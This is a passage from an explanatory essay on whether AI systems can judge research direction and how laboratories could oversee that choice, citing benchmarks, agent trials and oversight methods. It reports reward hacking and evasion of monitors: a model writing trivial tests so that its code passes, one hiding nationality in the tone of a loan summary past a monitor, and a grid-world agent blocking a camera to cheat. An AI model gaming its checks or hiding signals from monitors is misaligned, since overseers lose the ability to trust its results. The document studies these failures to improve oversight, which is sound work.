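Models judge research ideas much better when they are trained on publication records than when they are simply asked for a judgment. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained small models to predict the prestige of the journal that had published an idea. The models saw only the research question and its theoretical framing, and sorted ideas into four levels of journal, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Across eight fields, the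 best model in each was right between 55.0% and 85.5% of the time.

| Who judged the management ideas | Correct level |
|---|---|
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual journal editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of the editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on past journal decisions | 59.2% |

The experts' majority vote covers only the 89 of 120 ideas on which they didn't tie. The comparison also favours the trained model, which had seen thousands of examples of the exact labels it had to predict. The experts had not, and they usually judge complete papers with methods and results.

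The leading models were also lenient, as in the study by Ho and colleagues. Six of the 11 never put an idea in the lowest category. Gong and colleagues suspect that the leniency comes from training models to please people. Ho and colleagues found some evidence against that explanation, because one model they tested was about as lenient before that kind of training as after it.

Gong and colleagues preferred journal decisions to citations partly because citations take years to build up. But their measure still reflects prestige, and it leaves out every idea that no journal published, including good questions whose experiments failed.

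### Good judgement or conformity

A model that predicts what a field will publish or reward may have good judgement, or it may have learned the field's habits. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) largely removes this distinction by following the philosopher Immanuel Kant in defining taste as a sense that a community shares. The paper describes one model that learns from citations to judge which of two papers is better, and another that learns to propose ideas the first would rate highly.

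A reasonable case for this approach is that a field's choices combine the knowledge of thousands of people, many of whom have tried things they never published. If none of them pursues a question that looks promising, it may have a flaw that an outsider can't see.

A model trained to predict what a field will publish is least useful when the whole field overlooks the same problem, and fields can be wrong for a long time. In the early 1980s, a model trained on what cardiologists were about to publish would have learned to favor studies of whether drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. It would have scored well until a trial counted deaths.

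Even if the field is right about which questions matter, an agent that perfectly predicted next year's papers would be proposing work that other people were about to do anyway. As the earlier example of two safety problems showed, a third team on a popular problem can contribute less than a first team on a neglected one. A high matching score could even be a bad sign for a laboratory looking for safety questions that nobody is asking.

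Zhong and colleagues tested whether the proposals that matched no human paper were overlooked opportunities. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. Half of each group had a close match in the other group.

| Average rating (0–100) | Overall | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposals that matched a paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
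| AI proposals that matched none | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| Papers that matched an AI proposal | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Papers that matched none | 49.0 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues read this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were weaker, not merely different. The reviewers did expect them to succeed less often, but rated them only 1.3 points lower overall than the matched proposals, so whether a proposal followed the field made little difference to how good the reviewers thought it was. The gap between AI proposals and published papers was much larger, partly because projects that fail are less likely to become papers. The reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which could have influenced their ratings.

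The same data show more clearly that matching human ideas doesn't imply good judgement. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but the reviewers rated its proposals lowest by a wide margin. A model can apparently get many matches by proposing vague or conventional ideas that overlap with many papers.

### Two attempts at an open question

A complete project tests a researcher's choice of direction more fully than a list of proposals does, because the researcher also has to decide when an idea has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions of two papers that were not yet public, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when new data differ from the data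 a model was built for. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical problem themselves. Their initial ideas were also good, and both reviewers noted that these resembled their own first approaches to the problem.

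The agents did badly at deciding what to do with those ideas. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on it when the test failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

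Warnings from AI reviewers didn't change this. When the agents sent them drafts, the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents gave serious objections, such as the use of hand-picked examples, similar weight to the many minor ones.

Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail in this way. The reviewers knew the papers were AI-written, and each had spent months answering the question differently. But a second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. People chose both questions, so the agents only had to choose how to approach them. An agent that abandons a good hypothesis after one weak test would be a poor judge of whole agendas, where early failures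 are common and often uninformative.

### Why good experimenters can be poor at choosing questions

These results are compatible with TasteVal, in which the best model chose experiments more efficiently than experts. One reason they are compatible is that the model in TasteVal got feedback on its choices. Suppose an agent picks a useful experiment 30% of the time. If it can try 20 experiments and gets an exact score after each, it has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one useful experiment, and it will know which one. If it has to commit to a single question, its chance is 30%, and it may never learn that it chose badly. Skill at using feedback therefore might not carry over to a choice that provides none. Feedback doesn't explain why the model beat the experts, since they had the same feedback.

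Being good at one of the two skills also doesn't seem to guarantee that a model is good at the other. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model in TasteVal, but in Kanke's study only 10 of its 65 experiments went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious, compared with 42 of 70 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5's experiments were still sound, valuable and new about as often as those of the other large models, and reviewers recommended a larger study for them more often than for GPT-6 Astra's. It seems to be very good at choosing the next step but less inclined to depart from the existing line of research. Whether that is a weakness depends on whether the laboratory already has the right question.

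Developers can also train models directly on tasks with an exact score. Choosing a research question has no such score, so they would have to train on a stand-in, and the model would learn the stand-in's flaws. A model trained on researchers' preferences would learn to overrate whatever those researchers overrate, and one trained on citations would favor fashionable topics.

The human standard is much less clear in TASTE than in TasteVal, where an expert's best score is a fixed number that a model can beat. The safety researchers in TASTE agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, so on most pairs of proposals a model could judge better than all of them without anyone being able to show it.

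This also makes progress hard to track. In TASTE, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, matched 56% of the labels, while the newer and far more capable Opus 5 matched 51%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think, so better reasoning may eventually help. But each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the data can't show whether models are getting better at choosing questions as fast as they are at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had to assume that they are in their forecast.

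## How could the choice of direction itself be overseen?

A laboratory could oversee an AI system's choice of research direction by testing the system on old projects, running some of the proposals it rejected, examining its reasons, or limiting how much of the research it chooses. These methods all work better for small projects with quick results than for whole agendas. Laboratories may still have time to set them up before they let AI systems choose the direction. Kanke cites an early 2026 assessment in which the evaluator METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

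### Replaying finished projects

Back-testing means giving an AI system the records of a finished project up to some point, asking what it would do next, and comparing its answer with what happened. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a project's intermediate documents, meeting notes and code, and comparing the agent with people who attempt the same task. The results must be newer than the model's training data, or the model might have memorized them.

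Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, collected such records in bulk. Many researchers store their code in a system that keeps a dated history of every change. The team used a language model to turn these histories into lists of research decisions, such as replacing one component of a method with another. They started from about 15,000 papers at a leading AI conference and ended with 599 usable projects containing 13,271 decisions. The original researchers had later abandoned or replaced almost a quarter of those decisions, which a finished paper would seldom mention.

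They then showed a small Google model the first one, two or three decisions in each of 134 projects and asked it for the next one. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 4, giving up to two points for picking the right part of the project to change and up to two for the right kind of change. The small model averaged 1.33 without advice. Written advice drawn from the histories of 19 other projects raised the average to 1.62, while advice drawn from the same projects' final papers left it at 1.33. The histories therefore contain useful information about choosing the next step that is missing from the papers.

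This is better evidence about method than about direction. Every decision in the dataset changes a method or an experiment, because the code history starts after somebody has chosen the question. All 599 projects also ended in a paper at a competitive conference, so an agent can't use them to learn when to abandon a project.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a back-test on four AI safety papers from 2026. Seven models saw each paper's main finding, with the supporting experiments hidden, and proposed up to 64 experiments. A judge model checked which of the hidden experiments they had recovered. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of the seven from another. Results varied more by paper than by model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers.

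That could mean stronger models have no better taste, but more likely matching a paper is a poor test of taste. In the hardest paper, five of the seven hidden experiments concerned a single training technique, and a good researcher might have studied something else. The strongest objection to back-testing is that records show what people did, which may not be what they should have done. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, the post that introduced TastyBench, suggested comparing a model's proposals with the method that later worked. Its authors replied that this still treats the path the field happened to take as the best one.

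*ARE-bench* (2026) starts an agent from the unfinished files and failed attempts of a real research session. It grades the agent's next action against a checklist rather than against the path taken in the original session. But people have to write the checklist, so the test depends on their judgement of what a good step would be.

For whole agendas, it is also hard to find results that the model has not seen. Current models have read about how an agenda from 2020 turned out, and nobody knows yet whether one from 2026 was a good choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing weaker models whose training data ends earlier. This would provide more test cases, but the results may not apply to the model that a laboratory wants to use. A laboratory could also use its private records if it kept them out of training data, but few laboratories have completed enough agendas for those records to be very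 informative.

Keeping better records now would at least make later back-tests possible, and it would take little effort. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents choose their own topics and, before running the experiments, record each choice in a log they can add to but not rewrite. For *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model design, researchers wrote or approved the specification for each of 12 smaller studies and registered predictions for 11 of them. They also published records of all 482 runs, including 31 that failed or were stopped. For back-tests of direction, a log would also need to include the options the agent turned down.

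### Running some of the rejected proposals

Suppose an agent picks 20 of 100 proposals and five of them succeed, a rate of 25%. The laboratory can't tell whether the agent chose well without knowing how the other 80 would have done, so it runs eight of those, chosen at random. Two succeed, which is also 25%. The best estimate is therefore that 20 of the 80 rejected proposals would have succeeded, and that the agent did no better than random selection.

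The result gives no evidence that the agent is skilled at choosing directions, but it is far too weak to rule that skill out. The table gives the range of true success rates consistent with an observed rate of 25% at different sample sizes.

| Rejected proposals run | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3% to 65% |
| 40 | 10 | 13% to 41% |
| 100 | 25 | 17% to 35% |

A sample of eight is too small to show whether the rejected proposals succeed 3% or 65% of the time. At 3%, the agent is an excellent judge, but at 65%, the laboratory would do better to run the proposals the agent rejects.

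The laboratory could repeat the exercise every month and pool the results. After a year it would have 240 chosen projects and 96 rejected ones. If the true rates were 25% and 10%, it would detect the difference about 95% of the time. If they were 25% and 20%, it would do so only about one time in six. If the laboratory replaced its agent halfway through the year, the pooled results would also average the skill of two agents.

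The check uses eight of every 28 projects, or 29% of the budget. If rejected proposals succeed 10% of the time and the agent's next eight choices would have succeeded 25% of the time, the laboratory gives up 1.2 successes a month. The check is expensive when projects take weeks but costs very little when experiments are very small. In Kanke's study, where every proposal was run, a set of five proposals cost about $15 when one agent wrote them and $24 when a team did. The agents that ran the experiments didn't know how the proposals had been ranked. A laboratory should copy this precaution, since an agent that knows a proposal was rejected may put less effort into it.

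The NIH once funded proposals it had rejected, although not to test its reviewers. In 2009 the US government gave the NIH extra money as part of an economic stimulus. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported that the NIH spent nearly $2.7 billion of this money on existing applications that it had not previously funded. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, compared such projects with those funded from the regular budget. The regular projects led to more publications on average, and those publications had more impact, so the NIH's usual process seemed to pick better projects.

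But the extra projects were not a random sample of rejected ones. According to GAO, the criteria for choosing them included job creation, the geographical spread of the money and the potential for progress within two years. Those criteria, rather than the reviewers' skill, could explain part of the difference in results. Gowder describes a smaller comparison of NIH grants to small businesses, in which 479 regular awards did about as well as 19 stimulus-funded ones, or slightly better. The researchers argued that the NIH could fund more low-scoring proposals without getting worse results, but 19 awards are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

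The main weakness of this method is that it needs a measure of success that people accept and can obtain quickly. A laboratory can run eight rejected experiments in an afternoon, but testing eight rejected research agendas would take much longer. The method can also select only from written proposals, so it misses any question that no agent thought of.

### Judging the reasons for a choice

When results would arrive too late, overseers can examine the argument for a direction instead. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. One might argue that a laboratory should study deception next, and the other that it should study power seeking. The hope is that the dispute narrows to a point the judge can settle, such as whether current models ever seek power in realistic tests. Overseers can also split the choice into smaller questions, answer each,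 and combine the answers.

Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement. For example, deciding whether to study power seeking in a deliberately misbehaving model requires judging how much that model reveals about a future one. Experts disagree about this, and a mistake would undermine the conclusion. Decomposition would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

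Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose that a direction is worth pursuing only if three claims are true, and that judges correctly give each an 80% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. If all three depend on the same assumption about future models, it could be as high as 80%. Judges who assess each claim correctly could therefore still badly misjudge the direction. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods of debate and decomposition have no satisfactory way to handle such dependence.

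The choice of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the order of the arguments strongly influenced some AI judges. One group of judges running on Gemma, a family of small Google models, was right 77.0% of the time before a debate, 94.8% after hearing the arguments in the original order, and only 29.3% when the order was reversed. Gemma's stated confidence stayed above 93% throughout the study, so an overseer could not have used it to spot the wrong verdicts.

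Baig and colleagues saw a milder version of this when models compared safety proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Laboratories can present both orders and average the verdicts, which takes little extra work and is worth doing. But in TASTE, the models that were more sensitive to order tended to agree less with the researchers even after averaging.

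People can also discuss proposals without AI, as the researchers did for TASTE. For every 15 proposals, four researchers each spent 90 minutes rating them and 60 minutes discussing them. That is 40 minutes of researchers' time per proposal, or about 67 hours for a hundred proposals. This is small compared with months of computing time, but ten minutes per person is very little for a decision about a whole agenda. Laboratories could spend much longer on the few proposals that matter most.

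Discussion can correct misreadings, but two people who understand each other can still disagree about what to expect or what matters. Discussion is still useful if it reveals why they disagree. For example, if one researcher expects future models to hide their goals and the other doesn't, it may be worth running an experiment on that question before the laboratory chooses between their proposals.

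Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies give researchers proposals from their own narrow specialties, to reduce disagreements about how well a technique will work. But in the Norwegian grant reviews described earlier, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed more than others, and specialists may also be the wrong people to choose between specialties.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

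The methods so far check an agent's choices after it has made them. Developers could also change how they train the agent to choose. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. Usually, each action also gets credit for rewards that arrive later. An automated researcher trained this way could learn to pick easy questions and lenient metrics early on, because these would make its later results look better.

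Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent is trained only on the reward for its current step:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the step will help later. For instance, an agent that proposes a metric earns a reward if the overseer expects the metric to be informative, and gains nothing more if the metric later turns out to be easy to score well on. In 2023, Leike described rewarding research proposals when they arrive rather than when the project ends, and this approach makes that idea precise.

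One of the experiments closely resembles an agent choosing its own metric. A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge rewarded tests that were correct, but didn't check whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that even a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, even though both models had received the same feedback on each step.

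In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used only its own summary to decide whether to lend. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants. The monitor, which looked for mentions of nationality, missed this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

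The third experiment tested what happens when the overseer's foresight is poor. In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one block into a hole watched by a camera, but could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two. With accurate approval, the MONA agent did the task properly. As Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead became less reliable. With large errors, it had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, which also made cheating more likely. Even then, an agent that planned an intermediate number of steps ahead did the task without cheating.

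This is encouraging for overseers with imperfect judgement, but the errors in the grid world were random. In the second study by Si and colleagues, reviewers overrated the AI-written ideas as a group, largely because they assumed that the experiments would work. An agent trained on such approval would learn to propose whatever sounds most exciting to someone who makes that assumption. MONA does not prevent this, because it removes the incentive for schemes that need several steps, and an impressive but poor proposal takes only one step to write. This is the strongest objection to using MONA for choosing directions, where a single proposal can commit a laboratory to months of work.

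MONA also has a drawback even when the overseer is careful. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would struggle to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. By the same reasoning, an agent trained with MONA would rarely propose a research direction that looks hopeless to its overseers but would succeed.

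Overseers who try out each step before approving it, to improve their foresight, may end up rewarding outcomes again. When Farquhar and colleagues did this in the loan experiment, by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Pilot experiments are good evidence about a project, but if a developer rewards an agent for proposals with successful pilots, the agent can learn to propose whatever does well in a pilot.

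Farquhar and colleagues expect that the best compromise will often be for overseers to predict how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent does next. They could consult a prediction market or a research team, but this is riskier because forecasters who notice that a hidden trick will earn a high reward might predict success without mentioning the trick. The paper did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, when developers could usually still detect and correct cheating.

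### Rules for the whole portfolio

A laboratory can also limit the damage from poor choices without judging them individually. The simplest rule is to reserve part of the budget for work that someone else chooses. In the earlier example of a model with three possible faults, reserving a ninth of the tests would have removed most of the remaining risk, provided that whoever chose those tests thought of the neglected fault.

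Under this rule, a laboratory loses little output even if the independent choices are mediocre. If it reserves 10% of its budget and the reserved projects are half as productive as the rest, it loses 5%. It is harder to find people or AI systems whose choices are independent. Copies of one model share their training, and related models may share preferences. In Kanke's study, an agent's ranking of its own proposals agreed more with judges from the same company than with judges from other companies.

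Using models from several companies helps somewhat, since the OpenAI and Anthropic models in that study tended to propose different kinds of experiment. But Tang and Yang found that different models' ideas were only slightly more varied overall, so a laboratory should probably give at least some of the reserved share to outside researchers. Those researchers should choose their projects before reading the agents' shortlist, or they may choose from the same narrow set of options.

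A coverage list deals with gaps more directly. Before the research begins, people list the kinds of failure that a safety assessment must address, and they later record which studies address each one. An empty row is much easier to notice than a missing paper. There is some evidence that assigning topics works. The agents in the study by Zhong and colleagues covered far more tasks when each received a topic than when they chose freely. But a list contains only failures that somebody has already imagined. Agents might also fill a row with a token study, so a reviewer needs to ask how much each study would have revealed if the failure were real.

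In a partial lottery, reviewers might fund the best ten of 100 proposals, reject the worst 50, and draw ten of the remaining 40 by lot. The lottery diversifies the laboratory's projects where reviewers are least able to rank proposals. It also lets the laboratory compare the reviewers' favourites fairly with the middle group, without setting aside any projects just for testing. The laboratory would still learn nothing about the 50 rejected proposals unless it ran a few of them as well.

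A lottery can't add variety that the proposals lack. If 90 of the 100 proposals study deception, about nine in ten of the winners will too. Laboratories would therefore need to use the reserved share or the coverage list to bring in proposals on other topics before drawing lots.

Whoever writes these rules must still decide how large the reserved share is, which failures belong on the list, and which proposals are good enough for the lottery. Those decisions are easier to oversee because they are few and stay in force for months, so people have time to argue about them. But a laboratory under pressure may cut the reserved share first, because the projects in that share will often look less promising than the ones the agent prefers.

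### Trusting taste learned on checkable problems

The most ambitious approach is to train an AI system's research taste on problems with known outcomes, then rely on it where outcomes are unknown. Developers have plenty of training material. They can train a model to predict the results of completed experiments, or reward it for reaching a score quickly on tasks like those Jaffe and Sherburn built. If that taste carried over to choosing agendas, laboratories would not need a separate way to judge each one.

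Bowkis and colleagues call the checkable problem a training proxy and the one that matters the true task. In their example, a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and the developers hope it will then be good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The two tasks look similar, and both require understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, a model could learn to predict their results perfectly without learning much about honesty.

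To justify relying on such a model, a laboratory would need evidence that skill at the training proxy correlates with skill at the true task, and that both the skill and the correlation persist when the model moves from training to real research. The first is the hardest to show because the laboratory can't measure performance on the true task, which is why it trained the model on a proxy.

The evidence is mixed. The advice that Gong, Gu and colleagues distilled from 19 projects helped with 134 others, but all of these projects were in machine learning. The best predictor Mule and colleagues trained was much less accurate on other fields. Bansal and colleagues conclude that models' predictions can already help researchers decide which ideas to test first, but can't replace testing them. If experiments still have to correct these predictions on problems with a clear score, laboratories have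 little reason to trust them where no experiment can correct them in time.

One way to test transfer is to check whether models with better taste on checkable problems also judge safety proposals better. TASTE is the obvious benchmark, and Baig and colleagues suggest using it to evaluate new training methods, but it is so small that the scores might show no sign of transfer even if taste transferred perfectly. The 19 models tested scored between 41% and 60%. With 92 pairs, chance alone moves each score by about 5 percentage points, so 19 equally good models would typically be spread over about 19 points, as these were.

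A larger benchmark would be feasible. Reducing the error to 1.5 points would take about 1,100 pairs, 12 times as many as in TASTE. The ratings and discussions for TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time, so at the same rate the larger benchmark would take about 1,100 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. That would be well worth the time for a laboratory that plans to let agents choose its research. The larger benchmark would still measure agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals are best.

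Training on one benchmark of this kind may also fail to produce good judgement in general. If improvement carried over easily between problems that are hard to check, models would probably already be much better at them, given how many tasks developers train them on. Developers are also likely to keep whichever training methods raise the TASTE score, so a higher score might mean only that they have found a method that suits TASTE. They would need several such benchmarks, with some kept out of all training decisions, to find out whether judgement had improved more generally. If it had, research on both AI capabilities and AI safety would probably speed up.

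Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying transfer in older models, whose training data ends early enough that researchers now know how many later projects turned out. A laboratory could train these models on different checkable tasks, then test which training best helps them choose among research problems that people have since resolved. This would be a fair test of transfer because the models would not know the answers. The laboratory would still have to assume that its newest model generalises in the same way as the older ones, and that choices whose results are known within a year or two resemble choices whose results take much longer to appear.
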